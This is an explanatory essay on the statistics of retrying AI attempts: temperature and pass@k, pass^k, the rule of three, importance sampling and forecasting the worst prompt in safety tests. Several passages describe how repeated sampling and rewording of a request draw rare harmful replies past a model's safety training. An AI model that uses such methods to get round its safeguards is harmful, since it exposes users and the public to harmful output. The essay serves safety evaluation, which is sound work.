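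So with retries, spread helps only when the best action is unknown or the outcomes are random. The spread must also be in something that affects success. Li (2025), in *The Variance of Thought*, measures how much the chance of eventual success differs between a language model's possible next words. If the standard deviation of that chance is $\sigma$, one draw finds a word that beats the average by at least $d$ with probability at most $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2 + d^2)$. To find one that beats the average by at least 0.5 when the standard deviation is 0.1, the model needs at least 26 draws on average. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the minimum is about seven. Li adds that if a model spreads its choices over many equally good phrasings, $\sigma$ is zero and retries gain nothing.

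To test whether the ReMax effect holds beyond the toy problem, Nishimori and Parmas trained agents on seven simulated movement tasks, such as making a two-legged robot walk. For each situation, they sampled several actions, scored them with a learned estimate of the reward, and used the best scores for training, so the retries were imagined rather than real. In six of the seven tasks, agents trained with more than one imagined attempt behaved more randomly than agents trained with one. They earned rewards comparable to those of a standard method that adds a bonus for randomness. They didn't consistently explore their surroundings more widely, and no single number of attempts was best for every task.

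### One temperature for many tasks

Researchers usually score repeated attempts by language models with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds, where $k$ plays the role of $n$. If each attempt at a task succeeds with chance $p$, pass@k for that task is $1-(1-p)^k$, and the score for a set of tasks is the average across them. *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls pass@k "quite a lenient metric" but especially useful for difficult problems.

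Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) popularized the measure in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which introduced Codex, an early programming model from OpenAI. They drew 200 programs per task, counted the correct ones, and calculated how often a random selection of $k$ would include at least one correct program. This is more accurate than putting the observed success rate into the formula. If two of 200 programs are correct, a random 100 of them have a 75% chance of including a correct one, while the formula with $p = 0.01$ gives 63%.

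They also found that the best sampling temperature depends on $k$. It was 0.2 for one attempt and 0.8 for 100 in a version of Codex with 679 million parameters. The usual explanation is that high temperatures give more varied answers, and variety helps when there are retries. *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?* (Jeong, 2026) shows that this is incomplete. On any single task, $1-(1-p)^k$ goes up whenever $p$ goes up, so the temperature that gives the best chance in one attempt also gives the best chance in 100.

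When every success is worth the same, a bold action is better only if it succeeds more often, and retries don't change which action that is. The earlier examples seem to conflict with this because they compared actions with different rewards.

The best temperature can rise with the number of attempts when the same setting is used for tasks of different difficulty. Jeong gives an example with two equally large groups of tasks and a temperature $t$ between 0 and 1. The chance of success is $0.60 - 0.30t$ on the easy tasks and $0.25 + 0.15t$ on the hard ones. Raising the temperature reduces success on the easy tasks by twice as much as it increases success on the hard ones, so the best temperature for one attempt is 0.

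| Attempts $k$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best temperature | 0 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.67 |

With more attempts, the easy tasks are almost certain to succeed anyway. A small increase in $p$ raises pass@k by $k(1-p)^{k-1}$ times as much. For ten attempts at temperature 0, that factor is 0.75 on the hard tasks and 0.003 on the easy ones, so increasing $p$ noticeably improves pass@10 only on the hard tasks.

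The best temperature can also fall as the number of attempts grows. In Jeong's counterexample, raising the temperature helps the hard tasks, which make up 80% of the total, so much that they become easier than the others. The best temperature is 1 for one attempt and 0.72 for three. With more attempts, the tasks that are still failing matter more, so a higher temperature helps only if it helps those tasks.

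In experiments, the best level of risk mostly rises with the number of attempts. Du, Yang and Welleck (2025), in *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference*, tested a model on mathematics problems and took its most common answer as the final one. Low temperatures were best for few samples and higher ones for many, although the best range changed little beyond 32 samples. When only one sample has to be right, they recommend a temperature 0.1 higher than for voting. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) found that, on difficult problems, some temperatures above the standard one did worse with few samples but overtook it with many, while a temperature that was too high never came close.

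The largest measurement is in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz, 2026), which typically drew 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, for four models and three sets of questions. For nearly every question, the chance of success had a single peak, either at temperature zero or at some positive temperature.

They then compared the best possible mixture of temperatures with a single one. The mixture beat each fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some numbers of attempts. Most of that advantage disappeared when they chose the single temperature to suit the number of attempts, because the choice generally matters only for questions that need about as many attempts as are available. With ten attempts, a question with a 50% chance per attempt fails less than once in a thousand times, and one with a 0.1% chance almost always fails. A question with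 a 10% chance succeeds 65% of the time, so a better temperature makes a real difference.

Someone can choose the temperature from the number of attempts without knowing how hard each question is. Orly and colleagues tested this by choosing temperatures on sets of questions with a very different mix of difficulty, and the loss was usually below 10%.

### Training a model for the best of several attempts

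Temperature changes how a finished model samples, but developers can also train a model to be bolder. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers to a question, a program checks them, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. Normally each answer gets its own reward, which amounts to training for pass@1. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, argue that this makes models prefer "conservative actions". An unusual approach that contains a good idea gets no reward if the final answer is wrong.

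They instead put the answers into groups of $k$ and gave every answer the reward of the best one in its group, so a failed experiment was not penalized if another answer in the group succeeded. Pass@k rose, and pass@1 did not fall.

Walder and Karkhanis worked out how to train for any $k$ up to the number of answers sampled. These are some of their results on questions that the models had not seen in training, with the percentage solved:

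| Model and test | Trained for | 1 attempt | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, mathematics | 1 attempt | 22.2 | 42.6 |
| | 8 attempts | 20.7 | 48.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, programming | 1 attempt | 67.4 | 72.8 |
| | 8 attempts | 63.6 | 79.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | 1 attempt | 2.0 | 8.2 |
| | 8 attempts | 26.7 | 44.5 |

In mathematics and programming, training for eight attempts improved the model's results with 16 attempts but slightly worsened them with one. On the puzzles, it improved both by a lot. Ordinary training had stalled on the puzzles because the model solved them so rarely that it had almost nothing to learn from. Training for several attempts led the model to try more varied answers, and it solved 84% of the training puzzles at least once, up from 12%.

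The loss on single attempts is surprising because the best policy for one task is the same for any $k$. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) explains that all tasks share the same model, so improving performance on one can worsen it on another. Training for pass@k multiplies each task's influence by $k(1-p)^{k-1}$, which concentrates training on the hard tasks. If changes that help the hard tasks hurt the rest, pass@k goes up while pass@1 goes down. If the tasks don't conflict, both measures can improve. This would explain why Chen's findings differ from those of Walder and Karkhanis, although nobody has compared the two experiments directly.

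Developers who also need good single answers have some options. Walder and Karkhanis optimized a model for eight attempts during the first 1,500 training steps and for one attempt afterwards. The final model did better with any number of attempts above one, and no worse with one. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) keeps the ordinary single-attempt objective but preserves the learning signal that rare correct answers provide.

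### Attempts that fail for the same reason

All the formulas so far treat attempts as independent. Real attempts often share a cause of failure, such as a misleading question or a fact the model hasn't learned. If a model succeeds on 20% of attempts on average, the chance of at least one success depends heavily on how those successes are distributed over the tasks.

| Success rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
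|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% on every task | 20% | 36% | 89% | 100% |
| 30% on half the tasks, 10% on the rest | 20% | 35% | 81% | 100% |
| 40% on half the tasks, 0% on the rest | 20% | 32% | 50% | 50% |
| 100% on a fifth of the tasks, 0% on the rest | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

When someone doesn't know which kind of task they have, their attempts are correlated, because a first failure makes a second more likely. Barakat and colleagues note that, in general, the average of $1-(1-p)^k$ over the tasks can never exceed its value at the average $p$.

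Multiplying failure rates from a benchmark average makes retries look much better than they are. The biggest Codex model solved 28.8% of its test problems with one sample and 70.2% with 100. If every problem had had a 28.8% success rate, ten samples would have solved 97%. For Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics, after ordinary training, Walder and Karkhanis report 51.2% with one attempt and 56.8% with 16. A uniform success rate would have given more than 99.99% with 16 attempts.

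Correlation between attempts also lowers the best level of boldness. Suppose the qualities of any two attempts have correlation $\rho$. The shared part of the variation raises or lowers all attempts together, so choosing among them gains nothing from it. The best spread becomes $\sqrt{1-\rho}\,\beta_n$. With 100 attempts, raising the correlation from 0 to 0.75 lowers the best spread from 2.51 to 1.25 and the expected gain from 3.14 to 0.79.

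The rule for trying until success also needs a stopping point, because each failure is evidence that the task is one of the impossible ones. In the third row of the table, the reward is 10, the safe payoff is 5 and each attempt costs 0.1. After five failures, there is still a 7% chance that the task is solvable, and a sixth attempt is worthwhile. After six failures, the chance is about 4%, and the player should take the safe payoff. If every attempt had a 20% chance of success regardless of earlier failures, the player should never give up. Applying this rule requires a count of the failures, which an acceptor can keep but an agent without memory can't.

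If attempts keep failing for the same reason, changing them may help more than repeating them. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, problems from a mathematics competition. Increasing the number of samples per problem from 1,024 to 13,312 at one temperature solved no more problems. Some new answers were correct, but when another model checked the reasoning, they turned out to be lucky guesses. A less careful acceptor would have kept them. Spreading the samples over different temperatures solved about 7% more of the problems. Across four models and five sets of questions, adding temperatures gained 7.3 percentage points on average, but it used about twelve times as many samples.

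That sounds more favourable to mixing temperatures than the result of Orly and colleagues, who found little advantage over one well-chosen temperature, but the comparisons differ. Orly and colleagues kept the number of samples the same and tuned the single temperature to that number, while Wu and colleagues used a default temperature of 0.6 for their average. Some of the apparent differences between temperatures may also be chance. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, the model solved a problem in two of 1,024 samples at a temperature of 0.7 and in none at 0.9. If the true success rate were two in 1,024 at both temperatures, 1,024 samples would still contain no success about 14% of the time.

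## Estimating a rare harm that persists over many attempts

When rejected attempts have no lasting effects, a long run of failures uses up only time and money. But a persistent harm has to happen only once, and no later success removes it. Anyone setting the risk of each attempt therefore needs an estimate of $q$, the chance of such harm per attempt, which is hard to measure when it is small.

### From one attempt to many

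Over $n$ independent attempts, the harm happens at least once with chance $1-(1-q)^n$. Multiplying out the power gives

$$1-(1-q)^n = nq - \frac{n(n-1)}{2}q^2 + \dots$$

When $nq$ is small, the later terms hardly matter and the chance of at least one harm is about $nq$. This approximation is never too low. It gives 10% when the true chance is 9.5%, and 50% when the true chance is 39%. But $nq$ is exactly the expected number of harms, however large it gets.

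To find when harm becomes more likely than not, set $(1-q)^n = 0.5$ and take logarithms:

$$n = \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln(1-q)} \approx \frac{0.69}{q}.$$

The same steps give about $4.6/q$ attempts for a 99% chance.

| Chance of harm per attempt | Attempts to reach 5% | Attempts to reach 50% | Attempts to reach 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 | 7 | 44 |
| 1 in 100 | 6 | 69 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 52 | 693 | 4,603 |
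| 1 in 10,000 | 513 | 6,932 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 51,000 | about 693,000 | about 4.6 million |

The formula also gives the $q$ that a given limit requires. To keep the total chance of harm below 1% over 1,000 attempts, each attempt needs a $q$ below about 1 in 100,000. (Whether anyone should insist on such a limit depends on the size of the harm and on what the attempts bring.)

If the attempts carry different risks, the total chance of harm is roughly the sum of their individual chances, as long as that sum is small. Suppose an agent makes 900 attempts with a 1 in 100,000 chance of harm each and 100 attempts with a 1 in 1,000 chance each. The sum is 0.109, and the 100 riskier attempts contribute 92% of it. Making the other 900 perfectly safe would only lower the sum to 0.1.

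### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Harm that persists should be measured by the chance that all $k$ attempts at a task succeed, rather than by pass@k, the chance that at least one does. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced this measure as *pass^k* (read "pass hat k"). If each attempt succeeds independently with chance $p$, pass^k is $p^k$. The two measures are equal for a single attempt and diverge as $k$ grows. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a pass@10 of almost 100% and a pass^10 of 35%. Even with a 99% success rate, it has only a 37% chance of getting through 100 attempts without a failure.

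Testers can estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. If $c$ of $m$ runs succeeded, they calculate the share of groups of $k$ runs that contain only successes, $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{m}{k}$. With eight successes in ten runs, the estimate for pass^4 is 33%. Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power gives 41%, which is too high because it can count the same successful run more than once in a group.

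*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) adds that testers should calculate pass^k for each task and then average the results. Suppose an agent always succeeds at one task and succeeds 60% of the time at another. Its pass^8 is 100% on the first and 1.7% on the second, or 51% on average. Raising its overall success rate of 80% to the eighth power would give only 17%. Similarly, if the runs share causes of failure, pass^k is higher than $p^k$, and *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) recommends treating a large gap between the two as a sign that the runs are not independent.

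Pass^k equals $(1-q)^k$ only if "success" means "no persistent harm", and most tests define it differently. An agent that leaves a fifth of its tasks unfinished has a pass^10 of 11%, but it may never have damaged anything. A run can also pass the test and still cause harm that the test doesn't measure.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out that the estimate also assumes earlier runs leave the outside world unchanged for later ones. Persistent harm breaks that assumption. If the third run deletes a shared table, the remaining runs may all fail, and the score will show eight failures from one harmful act. Testers can avoid this by giving each run its own copy of the environment and checking each copy for damage afterwards.

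### What a clean test leaves open

Suppose someone tests an agent 300 times and sees no harm. An agent with harm rate $q$ passes $m$ tests with chance $(1-q)^m$, so a moderately dangerous agent can pass by luck. The highest rate that still has a 5% chance of passing solves $(1-q)^m = 0.05$. Since $\ln 20$ is almost exactly 3, the solution is

$$q \approx \frac{3}{m}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval and works well for more than about 30 cases. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons, who may read about an operation with no reported complications or may not yet have had a disaster themselves.

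After 300 tests without harm, the 95% upper confidence limit on the chance of harm per attempt is 1%. An agent with that rate would have a 95% chance of causing harm at least once in 300 further attempts. This is because it had only a 5% chance of getting through the 300 tests without harm, and it has the same chance of getting through 300 more attempts.

The 1% rate is only the highest that the tests don't rule out, and the true rate may be far lower, so this doesn't mean that harm is 95% likely. Calculating the probability of harm requires an assumption about how likely each rate was before the tests. If every rate between 0 and 100% was equally likely, the chance of harm in the next $n$ attempts after $m$ clean ones is $n/(m+n+1)$.

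| Further attempts after 300 clean tests | Chance of harm if $q$ is 1% | Chance if $q$ is 0.01% | Chance if all rates were equally likely beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 26% | 0.3% | 9% |
| 300 | 95% | 3% | 50% |
| 3,000 | nearly 100% | 26% | 91% |
| 30,000 | nearly 100% | 95% | 99% |

The last column assumes that, before any test, all rates of harm are equally likely. This is a strange assumption because it implies a 99% chance that the agent's rate of harm is above 1% per attempt. Experience with similar agents usually gives a better starting point.

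Using the upper limit as the best estimate causes a different problem. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that this attempt to be conservative can backfire in later predictions and decisions. Suppose an old agent caused harm in 4 of 1,000 runs and a new one in none of 300. The new agent's upper limit of 1% is higher than the old agent's observed rate of 0.4%, so a cautious person might keep the old one. But if we treat every possible rate as equally likely before seeing the data, the estimates are 0.3% for the new agent and 0.5% for the old one.

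To be 95% confident that the chance of harm over the next $n$ attempts is below 1%, a tester needs about $300n$ tests with no harm. For 1,000 attempts, that is 300,000 tests.

Clean tests are still good evidence about common harms. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much a clean test should shift the odds between a given harm rate and one half as high. The test has 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean test multiplies the odds in favour of the lower one by about 14. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, it multiplies them by only 1.3. Even a clean test of 100,000 prompts can't double the odds when the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

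Improving a test can help more than enlarging it. Kaur illustrates this with a procedure that finds harm in 90% of tries against a bad model and 10% against a good one. One try that finds no harm with this procedure provides as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts at the 0.1% rate. A procedure that finds harm equally often in both models would not help tell them apart, however high its success rate.

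Published results don't always include what a reader needs for these calculations. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined reports of zero or near-zero results from AI developers. One OpenAI result came from repeated runs of a single task, while an Anthropic result counted tasks with up to 30 attempts each. In a report on Google's Gemini, a task counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 5 to 30 attempts. None of these counts can be used directly as the number of independent tests in the rule of three. A reported "0%" with no count is even less informative, because it may be a rounded 0.4%, and at that rate harm becomes more likely than not after 173 attempts. The paper examined only one selected document per developer, so it doesn't show how common such gaps are.

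### The same request 10,000 times

The full results of Angell and colleagues' experiment with 313 harmful requests show how much a test with one reply per request can miss. The researchers tested five open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They kept the wording of each request identical, used no tricks to get around safety training, and used a scoring model to identify harmful replies.

| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, one attempt | Requests with at least one harmful reply, 10,000 attempts |
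|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful replies to the same share of requests when tested with one reply per request, but their shares were ten percentage points apart after 10,000 replies. Llama's share was lower until about 1,000 replies per request and higher afterwards. Ranking models by a single reply may therefore give the wrong order for someone who expects thousands of attempts.

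The right-hand column shows the share of requests that drew at least one harmful reply in 10,000 tries. A request counts the same whether one of its replies was harmful or half of them were. If none were harmful, the request's true rate of harmful replies could still be 3 in 10,000, by the rule of three.

Two features of the experiment may exaggerate the increase. The single reply was the most probable one and the 10,000 were random draws, so the columns differ in sampling method as well as in number of replies. The scoring model also makes mistakes, and more replies give it more chances to make one. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, 63% of requests whose 10,000 replies were all harmless would still get at least one flag. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such models are fallible but don't report how many of the flags were false.

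The experiment shows that safety training can make harmful replies rare without eliminating them, and that sampling one reply per request isn't enough to tell whether they are rare or absent. It doesn't give a rate for any larger model. Size is a poor predictor even among the five models tested, since Phi-4 is the largest and did worse than Olmo-3-7B. The experiment also left out models that reason before answering, conversations with several turns, and the filters that companies add to their products. Jones and colleagues found prompts with small but nonzero chances of a harmful reply in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models, so the pattern isn't limited to small open models. But the Claude 3.5 models date from 2024, and their rates can't be used as estimates for the leading models of late 2026.

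### Measuring a rare event with importance sampling

Measuring a small $q$ by plain repetition takes many attempts. A standard error of 10% of its value requires about 100 harmful outcomes, and so about $100/q$ attempts. That is 100,000 attempts when $q$ is 1 in 1,000, and 100 billion when it is 1 in a billion.

*Importance sampling* reduces this number by drawing samples from a different source in which the event is common and correcting for the difference. For language models, that source is a modified copy of the model that gives harmful replies more often. The correction is possible because anyone who has both models can calculate the probability each one assigns to a given reply.

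Suppose a model can give only two harmful replies, A with probability 0.0008 and B with probability 0.0002, so the true $q$ is 0.001. The modified copy gives A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.2. The estimate then takes four steps.

1. Draw 100 replies from the copy. A typical result is 40 of A, 20 of B and 40 harmless ones.
2. Give each harmful reply a weight, which is its probability in the original model divided by its probability in the copy. The weight is $0.0008/0.4 = 0.002$ for A and $0.0002/0.2 = 0.001$ for B. Harmless replies count as zero.
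3. Add up the weights: $40 \times 0.002 + 20 \times 0.001 = 0.1$.
4. Divide by the number of draws: $0.1/100 = 0.001$.

A hundred draws from the original model would have a 90% chance of containing no harmful reply.

The method can fail if the copy rarely produces some kind of harm. Suppose it produces A with probability 0.599 and B with probability only 0.001. About nine times in ten, a set of 100 draws contains no B, and the estimate is around 0.0008, which is too low. When a B appears, its weight is 0.2 and the estimate jumps to about 0.0028. The average over many repetitions is still right, but someone who runs the procedure once will probably underestimate the risk and see no sign of a problem.

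Angell and colleagues matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies. The method also worked for false statements and for flattery in reply to harmless questions, and it helped most where the behaviour was rarest.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to events as rare as one in a billion. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, its method needed on average less than 1/800 of the computation of plain sampling, including the computation used to prepare the modified copy. Once the copy was ready, an estimate from 128 samples was within a factor of roughly 15 of the true value in 95% of cases. An estimate this rough can still distinguish one in a billion from one in a million, which may be all that a decision about $10^5$ attempts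 requires.

So far, Yang and colleagues have tested the method but have not estimated the probability of real harms. They used GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with about 120 million parameters, and Gemma-2 with 2.6 billion. Most of their events were the appearance of a particular word in a short text, chosen because they could calculate the true probabilities in another way and check the estimates. When the event required three given words, the method reduced the computation needed by at most a factor of 35, and plain sampling needed less computation for events more common than about 1 in 10,000. For an event like "the agent deletes a production database", nobody has an independent true probability to check the estimate against.

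Both methods need access to the model's internal weights, so for most commercial models only the developer can use them.

### One prompt or many

The estimates so far are for a fixed prompt, which is what someone needs when retrying one action from one starting point. A company with millions of users has a different problem, because its model receives many prompts with different rates of harm. The average rate alone doesn't distinguish the two situations.

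Suppose one of 100 prompts causes harm in 10% of attempts and the others never do, so the average rate is 0.1%. Someone who picks a prompt at random and repeats it 1,000 times has only about a 1% chance of causing at least one harm, because 99 of the 100 prompts are safe. Someone who picks a new prompt at random for each of the 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance. The expected number of harms is one in both cases, but in the first it comes from a 1% chance of about 100 harms.

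If only the expected number of failures matters, the average failure rate is enough to estimate it. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) drew 100 replies to each of 90 prompts per model and multiplied the average failure rate by the expected number of queries. It did this for three definitions of failure, from harmful replies only to a broad one that included gibberish, because the forecast depends on which replies count as failures.

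Small changes in wording can greatly change how often a prompt gets a harmful reply. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of their requests in 25 ways each, keeping the meaning and not trying to defeat the safety training. For Llama-3.1-8B, one request about spreading hostility to foreigners had an estimated chance of a harmful reply of about 1 in 8 million, but the chance for its most harmful rewording was 28%. A user who rephrases a request after each refusal is therefore not retrying in the strict sense, and the rate for the original wording is almost useless for predicting what will happen.

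Outsiders can measure rare behaviour over many prompts without a model's weights. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) does this by breaking one rare event into several more common ones. To estimate the chance of an extremely long reply, for example, the method finds the length that replies to a tenth of the prompts exceed, generates new prompts similar to that tenth, finds the length that replies to a tenth of the new prompts exceed, and so on. If the third of these lengths is the target, the chance of a reply exceeding it is $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001$.

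Eshra and colleagues needed as few as 200 evaluations. They included two leading commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but tested those two only for overlong replies. The prompts came from a mathematical recipe rather than from users, so they present the probabilities as a common measure for comparing models, not as rates to expect in use.

### Forecasting the worst prompt

Jones and colleagues tried to use a small test to predict how dangerous the worst prompt in a much larger deployment would be. They estimated each test prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that it would produce a harmful reply, instead of recording whether it did. This probability is informative even if every reply in the test was harmless.

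The forecast uses only the ten highest of these probabilities. The highest in a test of 1,000 prompts represents a one-in-1,000 prompt, the second highest a one-in-500 prompt, and so on. A plot of $-\ln(-\ln p)$, where $p$ is the elicitation probability, against the logarithm of the prompt's rarity is often nearly a straight line. Extending the line gives a forecast for rarer prompts.

For example, suppose the one-in-100 prompt has an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$ and the one-in-1,000 prompt has $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the trend is a straight line, the exponent shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The forecast is then $10^{-2.67}$, or 0.2%, for the worst of 10,000 prompts and $10^{-1.78}$, or 1.7%, for the worst of 100,000, even though no probability in the test results was above 1 in 10,000.

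To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated prompts asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to make forecasts, then compared the forecasts with results on 10,000 to 90,000 others. They mostly measured the chance that the model would produce a specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate without generating thousands of replies.

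The forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. That figure was 86% for forecasts that used 900 prompts to predict the risk at 90,000. The average error was still a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasts from 1,000 prompts were off by a factor of about 20 on average when predicting the chance of at least one harmful output with one reply per prompt.

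In a smaller experiment that was closer to real use, Jones and colleagues sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key piece of information about the substance. They included only substances for which none of 100 prompts reached a 50% chance of success, since those are the cases a developer would want to forecast. The average error was a factor of 1.5. In 75% of cases, the forecast was right about whether the worst prompt would have more than a 50% chance of success.

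All these tests drew the small and the large set of prompts from the same source. In real use, people change their prompts when they see what works, and new kinds of user arrive. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) explains how such changes can make a forecast too low. If one prompt in 100 million is of a dangerous kind, a test with a million prompts will probably contain none, while a deployment with ten billion will contain about 100. A line fitted to the test results would then describe only the ordinary prompts.

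They found such errors with real user prompts to a chatbot that were labeled toxic in a dataset. They measured the chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which had up to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they picked to illustrate a large error, they used 250 test prompts to make a forecast for 2,050 others, and it was too low by a factor of about 60.

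This seems to contradict the finding that forecasts are more often too high than too low, but Schwarzer and Niekum's mathematics explains both results. When the scores follow a straight line, random variation in the top ten tends to make the fitted line too steep, so the forecasts are too high. When the most dangerous prompts are of a kind missing from the test, or when risk rises faster than a straight line, the forecasts are too low, and the error can be much larger.

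The researchers' remedy is to train the model so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. During training, they repeatedly split the prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set and penalized the forecast error. They also blocked changes that would improve the forecast by making the model riskier. In a game where a language model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. The training also lowered the worst-case risk about as much as training directly against that risk did.

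## Testing which bad outcomes the acceptor lets through

Persistent harm does damage whether or not the acceptor keeps the attempt, while an accepted fault does damage only because the acceptor keeps it. How often accepted faults occur depends on how well the acceptor distinguishes good results from faulty ones, which more attempts don't improve.

### The faulty share

Suppose someone retries until the acceptor keeps a result. On each attempt, the acceptor keeps a good result with chance $g$, keeps a faulty one with chance $b$, and rejects the attempt with chance $r = 1-g-b$. To end with a faulty result on attempt $k$, the acceptor must reject the first $k-1$ attempts and then keep a faulty one, which has chance $r^{k-1}b$. Adding up over all $k$ gives the share of accepted results that are faulty:

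$$b + rb + r^2b + \dots = \frac{b}{1-r} = \frac{b}{g+b}.$$

The chance $b$ is the rate of faulty attempts multiplied by the acceptor's *miss rate*, the fraction of faulty attempts it keeps. The table compares two actions with the same acceptor. The acceptor rejects all other attempts, which fail in obvious ways.

| | Cautious action | Bold action |
|---|---|---|
| Good attempts | 50% | 1% |
| Faulty attempts | 0.1% | 1% |
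| Miss rate | 20% | 20% |
| Accepted faults per attempt, $b$ | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| Average number of attempts until acceptance | 2 | 83 |
| Faulty share of accepted results | 0.04% | 17% |

A bold attempt is ten times as likely to be faulty as a cautious one, and good results are 50 times rarer, so the faulty share of accepted results is more than 400 times as high. To bring that share down to 0.04%, the acceptor would have to miss only one fault in 2,500. Boldness raises the faulty share whenever it makes faults more common relative to good results. If it doubled the rate of both, the share would stay the same.

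With a limit of $n$ attempts, the chance of ending with a good result is

$$\frac{g}{g+b}\left(1-(1-g-b)^n\right).$$

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives this formula and calls $g/(g+b)$ the precision ceiling, since no number of attempts can lift the success rate above it. These are the results for the bold action:

| Limit on attempts | Good result | Faulty result | Nothing accepted |
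|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.2% | 98.8% |
| 10 | 9.5% | 1.9% | 88.6% |
| 100 | 58.4% | 11.7% | 29.9% |
| 1,000 | 83.3% | 16.7% | about 0% |

In every row, one accepted result in six is faulty. Retries only make it less likely that the player leaves with nothing.

Rejecting good results uses up extra attempts and also raises the faulty share. If the acceptor wrongly rejected half of the bold action's good results, $g$ would fall to 0.5% and the faulty share would rise to 29%. A stricter acceptor therefore lowers the faulty share only if it reduces $b$ by a larger factor than $g$. It also needs enough attempts to replace the good results it rejects. Iyengar studied an agent that repaired software, with a language model scoring each repair. When the agent had a single attempt, rejecting low scores reduced the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because nothing replaced the correct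 repairs that the scorer rejected. Iyengar's planning method used no scorer for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

### The Outcome Pump

Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, describes the Outcome Pump, an imaginary device with perfect retries. It resets time unless a stated condition holds. If the condition is that a coin lands heads, the user flips it once and sees heads. Rejected attempts leave no trace, so $q$ is zero and the only possible harm is an accepted fault.

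In the story, the user's mother is trapped in a burning building. The device takes no instructions in English, so the user gives it her photograph and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. The device also has a Regret Button, and pressing it makes a reset almost certain. But a burning beam crushes the user before they can reach it. The button was meant to exclude futures that the user regrets, but it excludes only those in which the user can still press it. If the user rules out explosions, the mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck.

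Yudkowsky concludes that no condition short of a person's entire morality is safe, because the user can't list every bad way of meeting it. In a note added in 2024, he explained that the example is about how much information a full description of human values would take, not about AI.

One reply is that the device only resamples and doesn't seek out harm as a malicious genie would. Accepted outcomes therefore occur in proportion to their ordinary probabilities, and firefighters rescue people from burning buildings far more often than explosions throw them out. To test this with invented numbers, suppose that in each run the mother has a 10% chance of getting out alive within 20 minutes, a 1% chance of dying in a fall from a window, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of being thrown out by an explosion. If the device accepts any outcome in which she is outside, explosions make up only about 0.01% of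 accepted outcomes, as the reply predicts. But about 9% of accepted outcomes are still bad, and almost all of these are fatal falls, which can happen without malice or a freak accident.

The condition in the story is also different, because it favours greater distances. Suppose the device accepts only 0.01% of outcomes in which she is on the pavement, dead or alive, but 99% of those in which she is far away. Explosions then make up 47% of accepted outcomes. If the user demands that she be 100 metres away within five seconds, rescue is practically impossible and the faulty share is close to 100%. So the reply works for a wish that is likely to come true in a good way and for an acceptor that doesn't prefer extremes. (It also assumes that a reset redraws events with their everyday probabilities. If only microscopic chance differs between runs, a fire engine that was ten minutes away will be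 ten minutes away every time.)

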